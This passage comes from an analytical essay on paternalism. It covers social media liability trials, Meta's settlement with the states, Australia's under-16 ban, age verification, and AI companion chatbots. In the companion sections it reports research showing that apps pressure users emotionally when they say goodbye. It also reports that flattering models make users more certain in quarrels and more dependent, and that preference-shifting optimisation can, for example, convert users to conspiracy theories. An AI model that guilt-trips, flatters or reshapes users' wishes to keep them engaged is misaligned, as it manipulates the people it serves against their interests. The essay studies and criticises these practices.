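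Much of the evidence concerned what the companies knew. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a message in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and the staff to "pushers". The message was a dark joke between colleagues and is weak evidence of company policy. A 2018 Meta document is more damaging, because it said that to win over teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens", even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. Lanier also used Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents for Meta. It found that teenagers who had been through stressful events had more trouble controlling their use, and that parents' supervision made little difference. The second finding, if correct, gave Meta reason to doubt one of the main safeguards it offered to families.

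Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media, and that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for only about a minute a day on average. But YouTube launched those videos in 2020, when she was about 14, so that figure doesn't measure how autoplay affected her when she was six. Meta's point about her home is harder to answer, since unhappiness may lead a child to scroll more, and we can't know how Kaley would have fared without Instagram.

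After more than 40 hours of deliberation, 10 of the 12 jurors, one more than the law required, found both companies liable for negligence and for failing to warn of the danger. They awarded Kaley $3 million and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. They then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million as punishment, $2.1 million of it from Meta. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by state prosecutors, and Meta said it would appeal that as well.

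A company can be negligent without manipulating anybody, as when a manufacturer sells a ladder with a weak rung. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud is closer to a finding of manipulation, but it doesn't establish which feature bypassed Kaley's judgement or how. The verdict also concerns only one person, so it doesn't show how Instagram affects the average child.

### Whether design can be separated from content

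Critics say the judge set the jurors an impossible task. Mike Masnick, who edits the blog Techdirt, imagined an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would still have endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but nobody would be hooked. If the features hold people only because of the posts, a lawsuit about the features is a lawsuit about the posts, and Section 230 ought to block it.

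The example shows that a feed needs appealing content to do harm, but its design can also contribute to that harm. Slot machines need prizes to keep people playing, yet Britain slowed down online slots without changing the prizes. An A/B test can isolate the effect of autoplay because both groups of users have the same library of videos.

The separation works less well for the software that ranks posts, because choosing what someone sees next resembles editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects posts under its own standards. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company expresses very little by showing Kaley whatever she lingers on, but a court that ordered it to show her something else would still be deciding what she sees.

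Liability could also restrict free speech. A company that fears paying damages whenever a teenager is miserable may delete upsetting but lawful posts, including people's accounts of recovering from an eating disorder. A rule against sending notifications at 3 a.m. gives it no reason to do that, because the rule applies whatever a post says. The free-speech objection is therefore a good reason to prefer precise rules about features to large, unpredictable damages, but it does little to justify leaving the features unregulated.

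### The states' settlement with Meta

A second major trial ended in rules of roughly this kind. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws. All 29 also accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 before a judge and an advisory jury. In the second week, Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Because of the settlement, no court will rule on whether Meta deceived the public as the states alleged.

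Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if other big platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The full sum is about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the changes to the apps probably matter more. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from them, stop notifications at night and during school hours, and offer them a feed that is not personalised.

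If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition makes sense because a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead, and then Meta would lose her attention and she would get no more sleep. Relying on parents is more doubtful if Project Myst's findings about supervision are right. But a limit that applies until a parent lifts it requires much less effort from busy parents than controls they have to find and turn on.

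### What Australia's ban has changed so far

Australia has gone further by requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025, and parents cannot permit an exception. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Children may still watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

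Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the ban and again about three months after it began (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
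| Children who thought most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account-holding fell by only about a fifth. Most of the children who kept accounts did so with little effort. Half said they still had one because the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% because their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18% because the platform had guessed their age wrongly. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta removed 1,536,000 accounts in the first year. This is compatible with a modest fall in use, since one child may have several accounts and can open another after losing one.

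Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change, and 65% of the children said the ban had not affected them. These results are very weak evidence on whether losing an account is good for a child. If losing one improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, the gain people got from four weeks without Facebook, the average for all children would rise by about 0.009, because the share with accounts fell by only ten percentage points. A change in the average would have to be ten times as large to be statistically significant in this survey.

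In a BMJ study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested the ban in another way, by checking whether social media use jumps at age 16. Adolescents just under and just over 16 are much alike, but only the older ones may hold an account, so use should jump at that age if the law works. The study found no jump among 408 adolescents. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, and 15% to 19% reported using a fake account.

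However, Barnes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a very large effect, with daily use at 90% on one side of the age limit and 45% on the other, so they could easily have missed a drop of ten points. There was some sign of one, since daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The ban did not keep most children off social media in its first few months, but it may have reduced how often some of them used it.

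The most encouraging figures in the regulator's survey are about what children think their friends are doing. Many of the American students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok stayed because they feared missing out, and a ban can reduce that fear even among children who stay on the platforms. One Australian child aged 10 to 12 said that it "took the pressure off having what everyone else has." The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed also fell, from 23% to 17%. The regulator cautions that publicity about the ban may have caused these shifts, in which case they may fade if children notice that their friends are still online.

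However, more parents now don't know what their children are doing. A child who uses an app secretly may be slower to tell anyone when a stranger threatens her. In June the government said it would double the maximum fine (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). Better enforcement would test the ban more fairly, but it would also mean checking more people's ages.

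### Whether immaturity justifies the same rule at 15 as at eight

Nearly every theory of paternalism allows more interference with children, though for different reasons. Mill excluded them from his principle. A soft paternalist will say that an eight-year-old's choices are rarely informed or voluntary enough to be binding. An economist who infers welfare from choices trusts them most when the chooser has long experience, which a child lacks. Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", so adults may stop a child from closing off options that her older self might want. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro argued in *What Is a Child?* (1999) that a young child has not yet formed a point of view of her own from which to govern herself. We can ask about Ruth's considered preference because she has settled values, but a young child often has no such preference to find.

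A few writers have disagreed. The educator John Holt argued in *Escape from Childhood* (1974) that young people of any age should be able to use the rights of adults if they wish. All of these reasons weaken as a child grows up, whether or not one accepts Holt's view.

The reasons for overriding children's choices also weaken at different speeds as children grow up. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked people of different ages to make hypothetical decisions about medical treatment. The 14-year-olds did about as well as adults, while the nine-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well. In 2019, Grace Icenogle and colleagues reported tests of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The ability to reason in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint when tempted kept improving past 18.

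Suppose Ruth has a niece, Ella. At eight, Ella cannot know what it would mean to have strangers comment on her photographs, so keeping her off Instagram overrides little judgement. At 15, she can probably decide on a Sunday afternoon how much time she wants to spend there, about as well as Ruth can, but at midnight she will find it harder than Ruth does to put the phone down. This supports a limit that Ella helps to choose and cannot lift at night, but it is a poor argument for barring her from having an account, because a ban gives no weight to the judgement she has on Sunday.

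A 15-year-old also loses more from a ban than an eight-year-old does. Before the ban, one young Australian with a job told the regulator's researchers that the staff used Snapchat to swap shifts. Mill thought judgement grows with use, and someone who gets her first account on her 16th birthday, with every feature turned on, has had no practice at managing it. The evidence that waiting protects her is also weak. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, found that young Australians who had started using social media earlier had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But starting age accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety, and troubled children may start sooner.

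Defenders of a single age limit have two good replies. First, testing each teenager's maturity would be expensive, intrusive and easy to get wrong, which is why countries also use fixed ages for driving and buying alcohol. Second, a common rule can help teenagers however mature they are. If Ella would rather nobody in her class had Instagram, the rule helps her at 15 as much as at eight. But there is little sign that most teenagers see the law this way. Only 25% of the social media users in the study by Bilston and colleagues planned to stop when the ban began. On average, the children in the regulator's survey thought 13.6 was the right age for an account, while their parents said about 15.

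Some of the alternatives relax restrictions as children get older. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the act would bar platforms from giving accounts to under-13s. Children of 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" set up by a parent, with limited contacts and at most an hour of use a day. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the act would switch off AI chatbots for minors and allow fines of up to 6%. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

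| Age | Australia's law | EU KIDS Act, as proposed | Meta's US settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No account | No account | No account |
| 14 | No account | A parent's mini account, one hour a day | Two hours a day and no nights, unless a parent agrees |
| 15 | No account | Own account | Same as at 14 |
| 17 | Own account | Own account | Same as at 14 |

Europe's graduated limits fit the evidence on development better than Australia's single age limit, though a one-hour daily limit that parents cannot extend seems strict for a 14-year-old whose family lives abroad. The American settlement gives parents the most say, so a teenager with controlling parents may have nobody else to appeal to. It also keeps 17-year-olds under the same limits as 13-year-olds.

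France's Constitutional Council struck down a general ban on social media for under-15s on 14 August 2026, before it took effect. MLex's *France’s Constitutional Council annuls law to ban social media for under-15s* (2026) reports that the Council objected partly because the law took no account of a child's age, maturity or family circumstances. President Macron has asked for a revised version. 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights group, also wants restrictions to follow children's "evolving capacities", and warns that bans alone may take responsibility away from companies. LifeLab, a health education programme at the University of Southampton, submitted a survey to a call for evidence. In it, 81% of respondents supported restrictions on features, and 46% supported a minimum age for signing up.

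### What adults lose when everyone must prove their age

A platform cannot keep out children under 15 without checking everyone's age, including adults'. PPC Land's *France's top court kills under-15 social media ban* (2026) reports that the French Council also objected to the law because every user would have had to prove their age, and the law set no rules for how. An age check overrides adults' choices in a small way. It burdens them in order to protect children, so it isn't paternalistic towards the adults.

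For most people, proving their age online is a minute's nuisance, much like showing identification in a bar, except that a website may keep a copy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which had been sent in to dispute decisions about age. A woman looking for advice on leaving a violent husband, or a gay man in a small town, has more to fear from such a leak than most users do, and may stay away. Software that estimates age from a face doesn't need documents, but it makes mistakes. If 20 million adults use a platform and the software wrongly classifies 3% of them as children, 600,000 people will have to prove their age some other way.

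Better technology can reduce these problems. A trusted body could check Ruth's passport once and put a digital token on her phone that proves only that she is over 15. A platform would see the token but not her name, and if the system is well designed, the body that issued it would not learn where she used it. Inside Privacy reports that the Commission wants at least one approved age-check system available in every member state by the end of 2026. Tokens do not help adults who lack documents or a suitable phone, and they do not stop an older brother from lending his token to a younger sibling.

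Governments have to weigh keeping children off social media against the burden that age checks put on adults. Australia's ban has probably inconvenienced adults little so far, partly because platforms have not checked many people. Meta's American settlement requires it to detect under-18s who pose as adults across its platforms and to have outsiders test its detection every year, according to Daily Journal. Meta may do this largely by studying how people behave, which spares adults from showing a passport but gives the company another reason to watch them.

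How much inconvenience adults should accept from an age check depends on what it keeps children away from. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. Age checks are harder to justify for social media because most of its content is lawful for children to read, so the checks protect children from much less relative to the inconvenience to adults. Rules that turn off autoplay, streaks and night-time notifications by default for everyone need no age check.

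### From a child's case to limits on adults

The Los Angeles jurors found that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, "when used by a minor". Much of the evidence behind that finding also applies to adults. Autoplay prolongs viewing at 40 as it does at 14, and a company that misleads parents about a risk is probably misleading other customers too. But the premise that the user cannot yet judge for herself does not apply to adults. Without it, a government that wants to restrict Ruth's scrolling has to show that it is involuntary or does her serious harm, which a verdict about Kaley does not show.

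In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to sell adults books that might corrupt the young. The Court said that this was "to burn the house to roast the pig". Banning endless feeds for everyone, on the ground that children cannot resist them, would have the same fault unless there was no less restrictive way to protect children.

Some of the remedies for children can be adapted for adults by letting the user, rather than a parent, control them. Under the settlement, a parent can lift a teenager's two-hour limit. An adult like Ruth could have a limit that she can lift herself, perhaps after a short wait. The duty to warn needs even less adjustment.

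Kaley is now an adult, and her case suggests another reason to help adults. If she still scrolls for hours, she is following a habit that formed before she was old enough to agree to it, so her choices today are weaker evidence of what she would have wanted without the app. That can't justify taking the app away from her, because people also acquire their religion and their football team in childhood, and few people think an adult's attachment to them is less her own as a result. But it does give her good grounds to demand that the company offer an easy way to reset her feed, turn off the features that hooked her or leave for good.

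## AI companions and preferences changed by the product

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, one of the best-known apps, gives each user a single companion, while Character.ai offers millions of characters. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains much of the appeal: the software is available day and night at little or no cost, and users don't have to worry about annoying it. If Ruth can't sleep and doesn't want to wake her sister, a companion will reply within seconds and ask about the job interview she mentioned on Tuesday.

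A social media feed mostly chooses among posts that other people made, but an AI companion writes new sentences for Ruth in response to what she types, which may include when she feels lonely and what she is ashamed of. Months of conversation could also change what she wants from other people. To judge whether a bet or an hour of scrolling went against her wishes, we can ask what she would want when calm and free of the product's influence. With a companion, that question may have no clear answer, because the companion may have helped to shape the wishes she would base her answer on.

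### What happens when a user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of some very long conversations. These goodbyes let an app detect when a user has decided to leave.

The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each app. In each one, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellbeing, never did this in the test,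 so the behaviour is avoidable.

To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie's response, chosen at random, was either an ordinary farewell or one of five lines based on the apps' replies. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people then stayed | Messages they then sent |
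|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Objects that it is too soon to leave | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

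The hint was a promise to say "one more thing" before the person left. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on an established bond.

People did not seem to stay because they expected to enjoy it. In the second experiment, people who had chatted for 15 minutes rated how much they would enjoy continuing at 57 out of 100 after the hint and 58 after an ordinary farewell, but their curiosity was higher after the hint, at 68 against 52. With the other tactics, some people wrote back because they were angry. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to go. Many were polite, including one who told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

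These ratings measure how people felt when the reply arrived, so they don't show whether people enjoyed the extra time. Curiosity can be a good reason to keep talking, as it is to keep reading a novel, and losing 82 seconds harms hardly anyone. But the participants had just started talking to Jessie and were paid to take part. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find a plea to stay much harder to ignore, or might have learned to dismiss it.

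Most of these replies are manipulative on Noggle's account, under which it is wrong to give people beliefs or feelings that the manipulator thinks unwarranted. The companies presumably don't believe that a companion suffers when Ruth goes to bed, yet the reply encourages her to feel guilty. The hint encourages her to believe that the companion has something particular to tell her, when the software may not produce anything to tell her until she asks. It is harder to say who the manipulator is, because a model trained on human dialogue can produce a clingy line that no employee wrote or wanted, and testers outside the company can't distinguish that from deliberate design. But a company can run the same test on its own app, and if it leaves the replies in after that, it does so by choice.

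The most effective tactic may not drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after a reply that pretended to hold the user back, and 43 after the hint, even though people recognised the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye.

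### Loneliness, dependence and flattery

AI companions can help lonely people, at least for a while. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, describes earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Feeling heard explained part of the benefit.

The benefit looks smaller over longer periods. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2026), psychologists assigned about 300 new university students to exchange daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, exchange them with a chatbot designed to be supportive, or keep a short journal. After two weeks, the students who had written to another student were less lonely, while the chatbot had reduced loneliness little more than the journal had. However, a university can find people for its students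 to write to more easily than a housebound widower can find someone himself.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 183 people who used either Replika or word games every day for three weeks. On average, Replika neither helped nor harmed its users' social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reported a follow-up four weeks later, which found that the word games had been more habit-forming. This is good evidence that companions are not habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But people who chat for a few minutes a day because a researcher asked them to may differ greatly from people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours.

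Heavy users seem to be worse off. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and StateScoop reported that higher daily use went with more loneliness and dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Loneliness and heavy use could each have led to the other for one user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else." Another user complained to her companion that it no longer seemed as invested in their relationship.

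Flattery is a clearer danger. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

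A company that asks users which chatbot they prefer may find that they prefer the one that makes their quarrels worse. Time spent on a feed is a misleading measure of what people want, and surveys can partly correct it. But a chatbot's flattery can also distort survey answers, because it affects the judgement people use to give them.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many people treated GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, as a companion, although the company did not sell it as one. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it even more flattering. That August the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed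 the removal within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February.

OpenAI clearly overrode a choice when it removed GPT-4o, which some users had explicitly asked it to keep. Their case was strong because they had tried the replacement, continued to prefer the old model for six months, and paid for a subscription to use it. If a sports bettor's willingness to give up money is good evidence of what he wants, so is theirs. Some valued GPT-4o for creative work rather than for company. Others were losing something close to a relationship, and De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika's users described something like grief when that company removed erotic role play.

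OpenAI (2026) replied that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, that people could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. The 0.1% figure understates demand because only paying customers could select GPT-4o, and they had to change a setting to do it. If the figure counts all users and one in 20 pays, then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so several hundred thousand people may have wanted the model. But keeping an old model running costs money, and a company may reasonably stop selling a product that 98% of eligible customers don't choose.

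In its announcement, OpenAI did not claim to be protecting anyone, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in August 2025 that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly being led away from their longer-term well-being. By the end of that year, the company also faced lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. If flattery helped create users' attachment to GPT-4o, their wish to keep it is weaker evidence that keeping it was good for them.

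That doubt would not be enough for a soft paternalist to override these users' choices, because many of them were calm, well informed and consistent. They might have been wrong about their own interests, but so might anyone who stays loyal to a charming but unreliable friend. OpenAI's simpler defence is that customers have no general right to make a company keep supplying a product, so it can withdraw one without showing that they are confused.

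Unlike most breweries, however, an AI company may encourage its customers to confide in its product. A company that profits from an attachment has some duty to end it gently, and the 15 days' notice OpenAI gave before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT was short. It could have closed the model to new users and given existing ones six months. Instead, it kept GPT-4o available through its service for programmers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026), so the model remained most accessible to people with technical skills rather than to those most attached to it.

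### Judging by the wishes before, the wishes after, or the process

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed Aesop's fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference: a person stops wanting what she can't have, without intending to or noticing. He thought such preferences were a serious problem for any theory that measures welfare by whether people have what they want. Such a theory implies that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them.

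Jon Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people learn through experience and from those they deliberately cultivate, as Stoics and Buddhists do when they train themselves to want less. One rough test is whether the preference survives when the missing option returns. Suppose Ruth, after a year with an AI companion, says she prefers it to people, who are moody and slow to reply. If she has hardly seen anyone all year, this may be sour grapes. If she still says so after three months of regular dinners with friends, she probably does prefer the companion.

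Elster's account covers only part of the problem, because nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach to profit from his change of mind. Elster treated deliberate manipulation by other people as a separate matter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks what software should aim at when its own behaviour changes what the user wants. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Software that maximises his satisfaction over time will convert him, because he will be annoyed briefly and then content for much longer.

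Their reasoning also applies to Ruth. Suppose a companion can either leave her friendships alone or draw her away from them for ten weeks. At first she values each week of being drawn away at −1 and each week of being left alone at 0. After the first week, she values each week of being drawn away at +1 instead.

| Whose wishes count | Value of ten weeks of being drawn away | What the companion should do |
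|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at the start | 10 × (−1) = −10 | Leave her friendships alone |
| Ruth's in each week, as she then is | −1 + 9 × 1 = +8 | Draw her away |
| Ruth's at the end | 10 × 1 = +10 | Draw her away |
| Ruth's at the start and at the end, if both must accept the result | −10 and +10 | Leave her friendships alone |

If we judge a company's influence on Ruth by her later wishes, the more completely it changes her, the better its record looks. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to judging influence this way. Training a feed on clicks rewards whatever satisfies the user at each moment. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, which rewards any reply that wins them over, including by flattery.

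Relying on Ruth's original wishes also causes problems. In another of their examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves only his original wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable. A therapy chatbot that did the same could reinforce habits of thought that a patient would otherwise have outgrown. Requiring both the earlier and the later self to accept the result avoids these harms, but it also rules out a lot of education and therapy that people resist at first and are later glad of. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each one either allowed influence that people would object to or was far too cautious.

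Suppose instead that Ruth is shy and her sister drags her to a choir. She hates the first week and loves the next nine. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would think her sister had done her a favour. The difference must lie partly in how her wishes changed. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed had she been paying attention. Ruth found out what singing in a choir was like by doing it, and she could see what her sister was trying to do. She would probably have resisted the companion's influence if she had known that the companion gave a hurt-sounding reply whenever she mentioned her friends, and that the company kept those replies because they stopped people from cancelling.

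This test can fail if the product changes Ruth so much that she also approves of the process, as members of a cult often approve of how the cult recruited them. Asking her after some weeks away from the app would help. It would also help to ask her at sign-up which kinds of influence she accepts, such as whether the companion should encourage her to see other people.

Judging the process still seems the best of the three standards for a government to use, because an official can condemn a deceptive technique without deciding how many friends Ruth ought to have. Some people will dislike that this standard gives no reason to intervene if a companion is honest, lets her leave and is simply pleasant company, even if she comes to prefer it to everyone she knows.

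### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

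These rules protect adults and are mainly about the process, but they also require significant harm, which is a high bar. Keeping Ruth for another 82 seconds would not meet it, though persuading her to cut off her family might. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would not require significant harm for the AI interactions covered by its Article 17, and users could switch those interactions off.

California has done much less for adults. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft would have barred companions from giving any user unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators dropped this ban before the bill passed.

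A second Californian law, signed in September 2026, focuses on children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law commemorates Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, the law limits under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop companions from flattering children excessively, simulating romance with them or discouraging them from taking breaks. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, so an adult could face the child's time limit until the company knows he is an adult.

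China's rules intervene the most in adults' use of AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), since 15 July 2026 companies may not cater to users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence and damage real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation, which would outlaw most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that services must also give every user a reminder after each two hours of continuous use.

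| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | The same, and no harmful exploitation of their age |
| California | Notice that the companion is artificial, and a suicide procedure | From July 2027, time limits and no excessive flattery or romance |
| China | No fostering of dependence, no obstructing exit, and reminders every two hours | No virtual partners or relatives, and a guardian's consent under 14 for other companions |

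None of these laws bars an adult from having a companion, and most of the duties restrict only what companies may do. A rule against obstructing a goodbye probably takes away nothing Ruth wants, and reminders take her only a few seconds. China also requires companies to notify users before shutting down a companion. GPT-4o's users would have wanted such notice when the model was withdrawn in August 2025.

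The Chinese ban on excessive catering to users is different, because it can override what an adult wants. Alan might know that his companion flatters him, enjoy it, and see less of his cousins because of it. Under the ban, officials would judge whether he had become too dependent and whether his relationships had suffered. The same article forbids companions to produce anything contrary to "socialist core values", so these officials already have wide power over what he may talk about with his companion. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has come to harm, but the authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service.

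## What the cases share, where they differ and who should decide

When Chinese officials decide that Alan depends too much on his AI companion, they make a judgement about his life in his place. British ministers made a milder judgement of the same kind when they capped stakes on slots. The European Commission would give users an off switch and leave most of the judgement to them. The right approach depends partly on how a product works and how much harm it does, and the seven cases differ considerably on both.

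| Case | How it works on the user | Measured gap between choice and considered preference | Harm | Who is overridden | Milder measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | Random prizes, speed, disguised losses | With sound, players overcounted wins by 8 in 200 spins | Severe for a few | People who stake more than the cap, including contented ones | Britain restricted online slot design before it capped stakes |
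| Phone betting | Constant access, optimism about winning | Bettors expected to break even and lost 7.5 cents per dollar | Debt and bankruptcy for a few | Every bettor, under a tax or ban | Loss reports and voluntary limits did little |
| Self-exclusion | Blocks gambling that the person has renounced | People reveal it by signing up | Severe for many who join | The same person, later | It is itself milder than a ban |
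| Social media feeds | No stopping point, posts chosen to hold attention | About 31% of use | Small for most people | Almost nobody under optional limits, contented users under a ban | Limits and prompts help many volunteers |
| EU proposal | Autoplay, streaks, random prizes in loot boxes | No direct measure | Lost time for many, heavy spending by a few | Few adults, but minors lose loot boxes | The off switch is new |
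| Children's accounts | The same features, with less self-restraint | Young children may have no settled preference to compare | Disputed on average, severe in some cases | Children, and adults who must prove their age | TikTok's one-hour prompt barely cut use |
| AI companions | Flattery, emotional replies to a goodbye | People stayed 42 to 98 seconds after a manipulative reply, against 16 | Uncertain | Few adults outside China | Reminders and notices are new |

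The size of the gap is a poor guide to the harm. Allcott and colleagues estimate that nearly a third of social media use is excessive, yet an excess hour costs the average user only about 28 cents. Sports bettors' error is only 7.5 cents per dollar, but they repeat it with every bet, and online betting probably pushes some people into bankruptcy.

### Four tests for overriding an adult's choice

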